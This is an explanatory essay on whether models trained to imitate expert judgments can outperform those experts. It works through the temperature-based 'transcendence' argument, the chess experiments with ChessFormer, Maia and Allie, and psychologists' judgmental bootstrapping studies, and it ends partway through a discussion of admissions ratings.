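# Whether models trained on expert judgments can exceed the experts they imitate

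## What it means for a model to exceed the experts it imitates

Imitation training means training a model to predict what experts said or did. A radiologist labels a scan, a reviewer scores a grant proposal, or a chess player picks a move, and training adjusts the model so that its predictions match those records as closely as possible. The model gets no information about whether the expert was right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start their training in much the same way, by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Researchers can also train a model on narrower records, such as the scores scientists give each other's proposals.

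Research judgment, often called research taste, is the ability to tell which research ideas, proposals or experiments are worth pursuing. Whether a model trained on expert judgments can exceed those experts matters especially for this ability. Research results take a long time to arrive, and ideas that nobody pursues never produce any. Expert opinions are much easier to collect, so imitating them is an obvious way to train a model to judge research.

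### The ceiling argument

On the face of it such a model has no way to win. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Training rewards the model only for matching what the experts said.
2. A model that succeeds completely therefore gives the experts' answers back.
3. A model that gives the experts' answers back performs like one of the experts.
4. So it can at most equal the best of them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, states that a model that imitates experts perfectly will match them but not exceed them.

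Step 3 fails. A model trained on many experts' answers learns a distribution, meaning how often experts give each possible answer to a question. It can match that distribution without answering like any one expert, because whoever runs the model can choose how to use the probabilities. Suppose that on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions 60% of the experts are right, with different experts wrong each time. A model that fits their answers perfectly puts a probability of 0.6 on the right answer to every question. If it draws its answers at random from these probabilities, it gets about 60 questions right, like a typical expert, but the same model, without further training, gets all 100 right if it always gives the more probable answer.

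The temperature, τ, moves a model between these two ways of answering. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the 0.6 stays 0.6, at 0.5 it becomes 0.69, and at 0.1 it becomes 0.98. As τ nears zero, the model gives the more probable answer every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into theorems. They imagine a learner with unlimited data, in which an expert picked at random answers each question. The learner minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the answer the expert actually gave. What it ends up with is the plain average of the k experts' distributions:

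f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the question, y an answer and fᵢ the distribution of expert i. The expected score is linear in these probabilities, so a model that samples faithfully from f̄ scores exactly the average of the experts' scores. At least one expert does as well or better, so the ceiling argument is sound for that model. Lowering the temperature can raise the model's score above the best expert's, provided that the most probable answers score higher than that expert does. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, and they produced it with a chess model that outplayed everyone in its training data. They also note that the ceiling might not hold, even without a change of temperature, if some experts answered more of the questions than others.

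When the answers are numbers, training can average the experts' judgments directly. If the penalty is the squared difference between the model's number and the expert's, the best prediction is the mean of the answers the experts would give, and temperature has no effect on it.

A model that always gives the more probable answer does worse than random sampling on questions that most experts get wrong. If 60% of the experts are wrong, the model is wrong every time, while random sampling would be right 40% of the time.

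### What goes into a single judgment

Which mistakes disappear depends on where they come from. An expert's judgment of a case splits into four parts:

judgment = truth + shared error + personal bias + occasion noise

Shared error is the part of a judgment that most or all experts get wrong in the same direction on the same case. Personal bias is one judge's stable tendency, such as always reviewing harshly. Occasion noise is the variation in a reviewer's judgments of the same proposal on different days. Because personal bias differs from judge to judge, it also behaves as noise when many judges are pooled. A model trained on only one judge has no other judgments to pool, so it copies that judge's bias.

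Take an invented case in which three reviewers score two proposals out of 100. The first proposal deserves 60, but it comes from an unfashionable field and all three mark it down by 8. The second deserves 40, and because its topic is in vogue all three mark it up by 6. Reviewer A habitually scores 10 points high, B 4 points low and C 6 points low. With a few points of occasion noise on top, A's score for the first proposal is 60 − 8 + 10 + 3 = 65, and the full set looks like this:

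| | True merit | A | B | C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 60 | 65 | 43 | 48 | 52 |
| Second proposal | 40 | 55 | 41 | 42 | 46 |

The mean scores miss by 8 and 6 points, exactly the shared error, because the individual biases and the noise cancel in this example. In a real panel they would cancel only roughly. A model trained to predict the panel's scores under a squared penalty would output 52 and 46. It would remove A's generosity and the random noise in everyone's scores but keep all of the panel's preference for fashionable proposals, which shrinks the true gap between the two proposals from 20 points to 6.

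### Four senses of "better than the experts"

Whether that model is better than the reviewers depends on the comparison. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four. In what follows, a is the correct answer, m is the model's answer, hᵢ is the answer of expert i out of n, and E is the average over questions. The four comparisons differ only in the benchmark that the model's error, E[(a − m)²], must not exceed.

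| Sense | Benchmark | Formula | Value for the three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Average of the experts' errors | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 114.7 |
| Medium | Error of the experts' averaged answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 50 |
| Strong | Error of the best single expert | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 74 |
| Super-strong | Error of the best expert on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 13 |

(Cunningham prints the last formula with a minimum over signed differences, but his label for it, "error of best human by question", calls for the smallest error, as here.)

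The model that outputs 52 and 46 gives the averaged answer, so it has the same error, 50. That is much lower than the average reviewer's error and also lower than the 74 of C, the best single reviewer. It is still well above 13, the error from using A's score on the first proposal and B's on the second. A model that instead picked one of the three reviewers' scores at random each time would have an expected error of 114.7, no better than the average reviewer.

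Transcendence is the strong sense with "no worse than" tightened to "better than". Cunningham points out that either the strong or the medium test can be the harder one, depending on how unequal the experts are. In this example, the averaged answer beats the best reviewer, but if C had been nearly perfect, averaging in A and B would have made the answer less accurate than C's alone.

He finds the super-strong sense the most interesting, and argues that reducing noise and combining expertise will not reach it. That is a little too strict for numerical answers. If the truth is 50 and two experts say 40 and 60, their average is right while both of them are off by 10, so averaging meets the super-strong benchmark. This cannot happen with yes-or-no answers, because at least one expert has given the majority's answer. The benchmark also gets harder to meet as the panel grows, because one of a thousand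 guesses will land near the truth by luck, and nobody could have known in advance which one.

### Five ways an imitator could get ahead

Cunningham derives five mechanisms by which a model could exceed the experts it imitates. It can remove *noise* by giving one consistent answer where people's answers vary. Because people tend to write about what they know, it can use their *specialization*, answering a question about water like a hydrologist and one about insects like an entomologist. *Interpolation* joins pieces of knowledge that no one person holds, as a model would if it translated between two languages with no speaker in common. Different *priors*, or starting assumptions about which patterns to expect, could let a model trained on astronomers' observations pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Finally, people use *tacit knowledge* when they judge but cannot put it into words.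 A model that predicts their judgments well must contain that knowledge, and engineers can then use it in ways that the judges could not.

In his mathematical model, the computer can also fail to exceed the experts. If it learns from one noiseless teacher who writes down everything she has observed, and it starts from her priors, it reproduces her answers, including her mistakes. If she writes down only part of what she has observed, it does worse than she does. If experts write freely about subjects outside their own, their guesses dilute the specialists' answers, and the computer does worse than the specialists in their own fields.

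### Judging ideas and proposing them

A model can imitate experts as judges, by predicting the score that reviewers would give a research proposal, or as authors, by writing the sort of proposal that researchers write. People can have the ability to judge without the ability to produce, since they can often recognize a persuasive text or a good picture that they could not have made.

Cunningham treats a text or an image as a list of features and its quality as a weighted sum of them. People apply the right weights when they judge a finished piece, but this knowledge is tacit. They cannot report the weights, so they make mistakes when they design a piece from scratch. A computer that has recovered the weights from enough of their judgments can search for the combination of features with the highest predicted score. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who used people's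 ratings of summaries to train a model to write them. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the raters had explicit rubrics and that, as far as he could tell, the human writers had no particular incentive to satisfy them.

A model can therefore propose better things than the experts it imitates would, but the judgments that steer it are still only as good as theirs. In the invented panel above, a search for high-scoring proposals would drift towards fashionable topics, because the reviewers give those higher scores. Research judgment mostly involves evaluating ideas, and the fact that good ideas are easier to recognize than to produce doesn't help a model evaluate them better than the experts do.

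### What counts as correct

All four senses need a criterion, a standard for scoring both the model and the experts. The invented panel had one because the example stipulates each proposal's true merit. For some tasks, the only standard is what people think. For example, a sentence means roughly what readers take it to mean. Cunningham observes that in content moderation, the correct decision is by definition either the majority vote of paid raters or the considered ruling of a senior employee.

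This rules out some senses of exceeding the experts. If the criterion is the panel's mean score, a model can at best tie with that mean, though it can still beat every individual reviewer by being more consistent than they are. If the criterion is one senior expert's ruling, no model can beat that expert, so none can beat the best expert either. Errors the experts share also go undetected. The model that outputs 52 and 46 has zero error when scored against the panel's own mean, even though it is 8 points too low on one proposal and 6 too high on the other.

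Sometimes the standard is opinion only because opinions were easy to collect. Whether a photograph shows a dog is a fact, but most image benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so a model that correctly identified a dog the labellers had missed would be marked wrong. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known subjects, or blurring old ones, so that the tester knows the answer without relying on labellers. Research judgment can also be tested against either opinion or fact. Acceptances, journal tiers and citations record a community verdict, which is opinion, while experimental results and successful replications are research outcomes. Even close agreement with the community verdict does not show how well a model would predict research outcomes.

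### Whether human data sets a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known case that imitation has a ceiling in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They argue that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability across many important tasks, because good human data is running out and does not contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs.

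Silver and Sutton extend the argument to systems that learn from expert ratings, such as ratings of a "scientist agent's suggested experiment". They call such ratings human prejudgement because the expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained on these ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences, such as the measured strength of a new material. People can still supply these rewards, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good instead of rating its recipe in advance.

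The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37, in the second game of that match. Every expert commentator was sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, points out that human raters might well have given the move a thumbs-down. Silver and Sutton imagine a model trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago, which might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get from one explanation to the next.

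Both men have since founded companies on this view. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports another version of his argument, that discovery requires variation, evaluation and keeping what works, and that a purely generative model cannot evaluate what it produces. He accepts that people can do the evaluating. A model that predicts expert ratings could presumably take their place, but the results would then depend on how good the ratings are.

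*FetchMan* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned in simulation to fetch objects by copying a scripted controller. Its success rate plateaued as the number of demonstrations grew from 5,000 to 150,000, and the researchers turned to reinforcement learning to improve it further. The controller switched between phases of the task according to a hidden variable that the robot could not observe, and more demonstrations could not supply that information. The robot also had only one teacher, whereas a model trained on the judgments of a thousand scientists who disagree with one another can pool them.

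Bowman (2023), by contrast, argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that human performance is not an upper bound. Language models train on far more text than any person reads, and many are also trained on which responses people find helpful, so nobody has to demonstrate the helpful behavior first. He adds that they already appear to be much better than people at predicting the next word of a text. This is a clear example because predictions are checked against the word that actually came next, not anyone's opinion of it.

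These positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. Silver and Sutton are writing about things that nobody knows yet or that everybody gets wrong. For example, averaging the judgments of a thousand people who believe in spirits yields a belief in spirits. Their argument does not rule out a model that beats the best single expert by removing the noise in its teachers' judgments, or by drawing on each teacher where that teacher is strong. Questions that every expert gets wrong are harder. Of the five mechanisms, interpolation and better priors are the most likely to help with them, but in 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear-cut example of a language model using either to get such a question right.

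## Sampling the most likely answer: the chess experiments

Chess skill can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. Rating systems turn players' results into a number, and chess engines, programs that play far better than any person, can estimate how much a move helps or hurts. There are also plenty of game records, because the free website Lichess publishes the games people play there. Zhang and colleagues used these games to test whether a model that learns only from weak players can play better than all of them.

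### Four propositions

Their theory has k experts, and fᵢ(y|x) is again the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A reward r(x, y), which the learner never sees, measures how good an answer is. The score of any expert or model f is its average reward over the test questions:

R(f) = Eₓ [ Σ_y f(y|x) · r(x, y) ]

A model f̂ transcends its experts if R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ). Because R is an average, a model can do worse than some expert on many questions and still transcend them all.

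Proposition 1 is the valid part of the ceiling argument. A model that reproduces the experts' averaged distribution, f̄, scores only their average, because the score is linear in the probabilities:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

By Proposition 2, a model scores higher than the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it does so when it always gives its most probable answer. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model's probabilities approach those of always giving the most probable answer, and its score approaches the corresponding score. If that limiting score is higher than the best expert's, the model's score is too once the temperature is low enough.

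A moderate temperature can help even when that condition fails. Suppose every expert is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 49% of the time on the other half, for a score of 69.5%. A model that always gives the experts' more probable answer gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it scores 50%. A model sampled at a temperature of 0.2 scores about 72.5%, because the 90% rises to almost 100% while the 49% falls only to 45%.

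Propositions 3 and 4 describe cases in which the most probable answer is always right. In Proposition 3 there is one expert, who picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. The random picks are spread evenly over all the answers, so the best answer is still the most probable as long as ρ is below 1. In a position with 20 legal moves, one of them best, a player with ρ = 0.9 finds the best move 14.5% of the time and plays each of the others 4.5% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies but always plays the most probable move will find the best one every time.

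In Proposition 4 there are k specialists, each perfect in one field and guessing at random everywhere else. With ten specialists and 20 possible answers, one expert is certain of the right answer and nine guess, which comes to 14.5% against 4.5% again. The model beats every specialist as long as the test covers at least two of the fields. (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later separated denoising from two other routes, selecting the right specialist and generalizing to questions that no expert can answer.)

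Both propositions assume that mistakes scatter evenly over the wrong answers, and their results depend mostly on this assumption. If the nine non-specialists all held the same misconception, it would get 90% of the probability and be chosen over the specialist's answer.

The experts do not each have to favor the right answer, though. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who each usually choose a bad option, but not the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both give the right answer 40% of the time, and that the first gives wrong answer A the other 60% of the time while the second gives wrong answer B. Lowering the temperature on a model of either expert alone would make it wrong every time. The average of the two puts 40% on the right answer and 30% on each wrong one, so a low-temperature model of both would be right every time.

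### Two positions worked through

Some wrong moves in chess are much more tempting than others, so players' mistakes are not spread evenly. The table applies the usual temperature formula to two invented positions. In the first, 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among four other moves. In the second, 30% find the best move, 45% make the same blunder and 25% play something else. At τ = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the first position, the best move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and the other four together get 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the best move's share rises to 0.16/0.25 = 64%.

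| Temperature | Position 1: best move | Position 1: each other move | Position 2: best move | Position 2: common blunder | Position 2: other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 9% | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 2% | 15% | 77% | 7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% | under 1% |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The best move is nearly as popular in the second position as in the first, but sampling the most likely move finds it only if no single wrong move is more popular.

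Zhang and colleagues define temperature a little differently in their proofs. They weight each answer by exp(p/τ), applying the softmax function to the probabilities themselves, instead of by p^(1/τ). At τ = 1, their formula would change the 40% in the first position to 24%, while the usual formula leaves it unchanged. Both formulas give all the probability to the top answer as τ approaches zero, and the propositions depend only on that limit.

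The propositions cannot establish whether a model gains over a whole game, because that depends on how often each kind of position comes up and how much is at stake in it.

### ChessFormer

To find out, Zhang and colleagues trained ChessFormer, a network with 50 million parameters and the same basic design as a large language model. They took games from the Lichess database for January to October 2023, which holds about a billion. They trained one version only on games between players rated below 1000, another on players below 1300 and a third on players below 1500. ChessFormer takes a game as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts the next character. The text doesn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The result of the game comes at the end, too late to help predict a move.

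Each version then played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The researchers had estimated the ratings of these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142. If ChessFormer failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, which amounts to always playing the most probable move, the versions of ChessFormer capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The version capped at 1500 ended up roughly level with the players it had learned from. The lowest cap therefore gained about 500 points, and under the standard rating formula, a player 500 points stronger than an opponent scores about 95% against them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, with only 5% of players below 1000, so the version capped at 1000 learned from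 players near the bottom of the Lichess population and reached about the middle.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-capped version had played at the lowest temperature. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low-temperature moves raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.80% to 39.95%. Much of that increase came from large gains in a few positions, some above 5 points. The model makes about 38 moves in a game, and a single blunder can decide the result, so a small average gain per move can add hundreds of rating points.

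Lower temperature also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model still chose a different move about 70% of the time. Other moves are often nearly as good, but the improvement looks more like fewer careless mistakes than the discovery of stronger ideas. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, "but just denoising of errors".

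The experiment also differs from the theory, which assumes that every expert answers every question. After about move 15, nearly every chess position is absent from the training data, so ChessFormer has to use positions it treats as similar to infer which move most players would have chosen.

### Why the 1500 cap brought no gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players varied too little. They argue that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. Most 1500-rated players would then make the mistakes that separate them from 2000-rated players.

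They checked this by measuring entropy, which is low when everyone plays the same move and high when players spread their choices over many moves. They divided it by its maximum for the number of legal moves, so it runs from 0 to 1. As they expected, average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

This support is weak because it rests on three datasets and the measure requires positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middlegame. Entropy also does not distinguish mistakes spread across many moves from a single common mistake. If the moves in the table above were the only legal ones, the first position would have a normalized entropy of 0.93 and the second 0.97. Lowering the temperature improves play in the first position and worsens it in the second, even though the second has higher entropy.

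A limit on the networks themselves would explain the ratings about as well. All three versions finished near 1500, and all three were networks of the same size that were not shown the board. If 1500 is about the best such a network can do, the third version had no room to improve, however noisy its teachers were. Training a larger network on the same capped data would help to separate the two explanations.

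Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which they directly controlled how much the experts differed. Five artificial experts sorted random data points into ten classes, each using the correct rule with its own random distortion. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best of the five when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Each expert's distortion stayed the same throughout, so the model was cancelling out personal biases as well as any inconsistency from case to case.

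Abreu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, got a similar result with language. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, and created 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it answered only about as many correctly as a single expert. The researchers made the experts' errors independent, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real experts err independently.

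A further test used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Several existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, answered more accurately at lower temperatures. The experiment did not test transcendence, because it had no identified experts for the models to beat.

### Maia and Allie

The idea for ChessFormer came from Maia, a family of models that McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two co-authors released in 2020 to predict human moves. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games apiece. Most engines search through possible continuations before choosing a move, but Maia just outputs the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to a temperature of zero. It matched the human move between 46% and 53% of the time.

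In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each version of Maia plays above the level of its training data. They compare Maia to a committee whose members "average out their idiosyncratic mistakes". According to Zhang and colleagues, the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 plays at around 1500.

The advantage seems to shrink as the teachers get stronger. For *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three versions of Maia 20,552 chess puzzles and credited each version with every puzzle where it found at least the first move. The 1100 version performed at a rating of 1411, the 1500 version at 1434 and the 1900 version at 1435. In most of the positions jk_182 looked at, the versions either all found the right move or all missed it. Teachers rated 800 points higher barely improved the puzzle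 results, which resembles how the three ChessFormers converged. But puzzles test calculation in particular, so they understate differences in other parts of the game.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) provides the best independent check, because its model, Allie, played thousands of games against people. (The two lead authors named Zhang are different people.) Allie learned from 91 million Lichess games and takes a rating as an input, so it can imitate a beginner or a grandmaster. The table gives each system's playing strength against weak and strong opponents.

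| System | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie imitating the opponent's level, temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia version closest to the opponent's level | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie imitating a 2500-rated player, most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

At temperature 1, Allie played almost exactly as well as the 1100-rated players it was imitating, as Proposition 1 predicts. Maia outperformed its 1100-rated opponents by roughly 150 points, less than half the gain that inspired ChessFormer.

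The results against 2500-rated opponents, in the right-hand column, are less encouraging. The first and third rows both show Allie imitating 2500-rated players, so the main difference between them is temperature. Always playing the most probable move gained Allie about 120 points but still left it 240 points short of the players it was imitating. Strong players calculate several moves ahead. A network that answers at once reproduces that only in part, and removing noise does not make up for the rest.

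Letting Allie search ahead raised its rating to 2528. It searched more in positions where a person would think longer. The search relies on Allie's estimates of who is winning, which it learned from the results of human games. Those results carry information about which play worked, so this version goes beyond imitation training as defined here.

### Blunders that many players share

Chess also provides evidence on how common positions of the second kind are. Anderson and colleagues report that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time. When it does, Maia would play the same blunder itself. In one of their examples, the versions below about 1500 all choose the same tempting but wrong pawn move.

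McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict whether over 10% of the players who faced a position had blundered, using positions that had come up more than ten times. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so blunders depend partly on the position and not only on the player's lapses. But a blunder that 10% of players make usually disappears at low temperature, because the model then plays only the most popular move.

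In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2, a later model that, like Allie, takes the player's rating as an input. They found more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chooses a blunder when it imitates the weakest players and the engine's best move when it imitates stronger ones. They selected the positions for this property, so the number doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that weak players' most common move is a blunder in a great many positions.

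The network contained the information needed to choose better moves. Jiao and colleagues defined 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and trained simple classifiers to read them from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, using the correct moves as targets, which raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%.

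Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had found something similar in an earlier model, whose code Zhang and colleagues built on for ChessFormer. That model estimated the players' skill from the moves alone, although it was trained only to predict the next character. Karvonen isolated the model's internal signal for skill and strengthened it, which raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

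A model that imitates weak players can thus contain knowledge that never shows in its moves, and lowering the temperature will not reveal it when the model's most likely move is wrong. It is less clear how much of that knowledge came from weak players, because Maia-2 also learned from strong ones and the retraining supplied the right answers.

### Imitating an engine instead of people

If models outperform their teachers by averaging out random mistakes, a model should gain little over a teacher that makes few. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of the moves in 10 million games. The best network, which plays without search, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. The paper describes this as grandmaster level, but the network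 remained weaker than Stockfish. Stockfish makes few random mistakes, and the network adds its own errors because it tries to do in one step what Stockfish does by searching.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the network rated 2895 reached only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. Ratings depend on the opponents, and ChessFormer's come entirely from games against Stockfish, whose weakened levels Zhang and colleagues had rated through games against Maia. If ChessFormer's ratings are off by a few hundred points, the 1000-capped version would still be ahead of its teachers, but the 1300-capped one might not be.

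Models trained on engine play have since become stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different model despite the name, trained a network on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. The network was rated 2374 when it played its top move and 2466 when it compared the positions that each legal move would lead to, on the same scale as the 2299. The same design, trained on human games, correctly predicts people's moves 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same test positions.

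Miłosz and colleagues took a network of this kind and trained it further through self-play, with wins and losses as the reward. Before this training, the network solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the right move was its second choice. Lowering the temperature doesn't help in these positions, because it makes the network more likely to play its wrong first choice. The extra training raised the score to 94.9%, mostly by moving correct moves that had ranked near the top into first place. It did not recover any solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

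## Replacing a judge with a statistical model of that judge

The chess models pooled moves from thousands of players. Decades earlier, psychologists had modelled a single judge and used the model in the judge's place. Goldberg (1970) argued in *Man Versus Model of Man* that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or illness adds occasion noise to his ratings. By this reasoning, a model that kept his strategy without the noise would predict better than he does.

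Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping, because the judge seems to pull himself up by his own bootstraps. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated resampling technique.)

### From ratings to an equation

The method has four steps:

1. List the cues, meaning the pieces of information the judge works from, and put each one into numbers.
2. Collect the judge's ratings of many cases.
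3. Use linear regression to find the weights on the cues that best reproduce the ratings.
4. Score new cases with the resulting equation instead of asking the judge.

Suppose a reviewer sees a novelty score and a feasibility score for each of 100 proposals and rates the proposals out of ten. The regression might give

rating = 1 + 0.5 × novelty + 0.3 × feasibility

A proposal with 8 for novelty and 6 for feasibility then gets 6.8. The reviewer may have given it a 5 at the end of a long day, but such lapses aren't consistently related to the cues, so they largely cancel out over the hundred cases. The equation does reproduce lasting habits, such as giving novelty too much weight. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends more than 100 cases when they come from real records.

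His earliest example is a 1917 study of corn judges. Experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and they agreed substantially with one another. A model of a typical expert reproduced their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts put too much weight on the length of the ear, and the model did the same.

### When the equation beats the judge

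Researchers in this field measure accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 when ratings have no linear relationship to the criterion and 1 when they follow it perfectly. Their main tool is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats both the judgment and the criterion as functions of the same cues. It leads to this equation:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | Meaning |
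|---|---|
| ra | The judge's validity: the correlation between the judgments and the criterion |
| Re | How well the best linear equation predicts the criterion from the cues |
| Rs | How well a linear equation reproduces the judge's ratings from the cues |
| G | How closely the predictions of those two equations agree |
| C | The correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained |

The derivation first rescales the judgments and the criterion to a standard deviation of 1. Regressing each on the cues then splits it into a predicted part and a residual. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re, and the residuals have √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²). Neither residual correlates with any weighted sum of the cues, so ra is the covariance of the two predicted parts, which is the first term, plus the covariance of the two residuals, which is the second.

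A model of the judge produces only the predicted part of the judgments. It therefore loses the second term, and in the first term Rs becomes 1, because the model follows its own equation perfectly. Its validity is G·Re, and subtracting ra shows that it beats the judge when

G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the equation, and the right side is the valid judgment that the equation misses. Researchers often call Rs the judge's consistency, but the name is imprecise because a judge who followed a nonlinear rule perfectly consistently would also have an Rs below 1.

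### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on data from seven American hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg measured accuracy against each patient's actual diagnosis, psychotic or neurotic. The diagnosis was also an expert judgment, but clinicians made it with more information.

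For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. These values give

ra = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

and a validity of 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31 for the model. (The actual average for the 29 psychologists was 0.28, because multiplying averages is not quite the same as averaging products.) The model gains 0.07 by applying the equation every time and gives up nearly 0.05 of valid judgment. With the other values unchanged, the psychologist would have won if C had been above about 0.13.

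Goldberg found that 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When he built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear equation, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
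| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

It is much easier for a model to beat the judge it was trained on than to achieve transcendence. The typical model fell well short of the best psychologist, and so did the average of all 29. The best model beat every psychologist, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify it without knowing the diagnoses. The psychologists' consistency, for instance, was unrelated to their accuracy.

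A model of the 29 judges' average did slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, raising Rs from 0.77 to 0.89. It had also revealed valid judgment that the noise had obscured, raising C from 0.08 to 0.13. With these values in the equation, modelling gains less than 0.04 and loses about 0.05. Averaging and modelling remove much of the same noise, so the gain from doing both is less than the sum of their separate gains.

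### How large the gain usually is

Doctoral admissions are closer to research judgment than psychiatric diagnosis is. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a test at the University of Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty gave the same students a few years later, while the ratings from a model of the committee correlated 0.25 with them. According to Armstrong, the model's ratings correlated 0.78 with the committee's across 384 applicants, and the committee admitted nobody whom the model ranked in the bottom 55%.

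The accuracy figures are much less certain. Only 23 students had usable committee ratings, so the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.19 runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.56. The comparison also leaves out everyone the committee rejected, and the ratings of admitted students cover a narrow range, which tends to lower the correlation.

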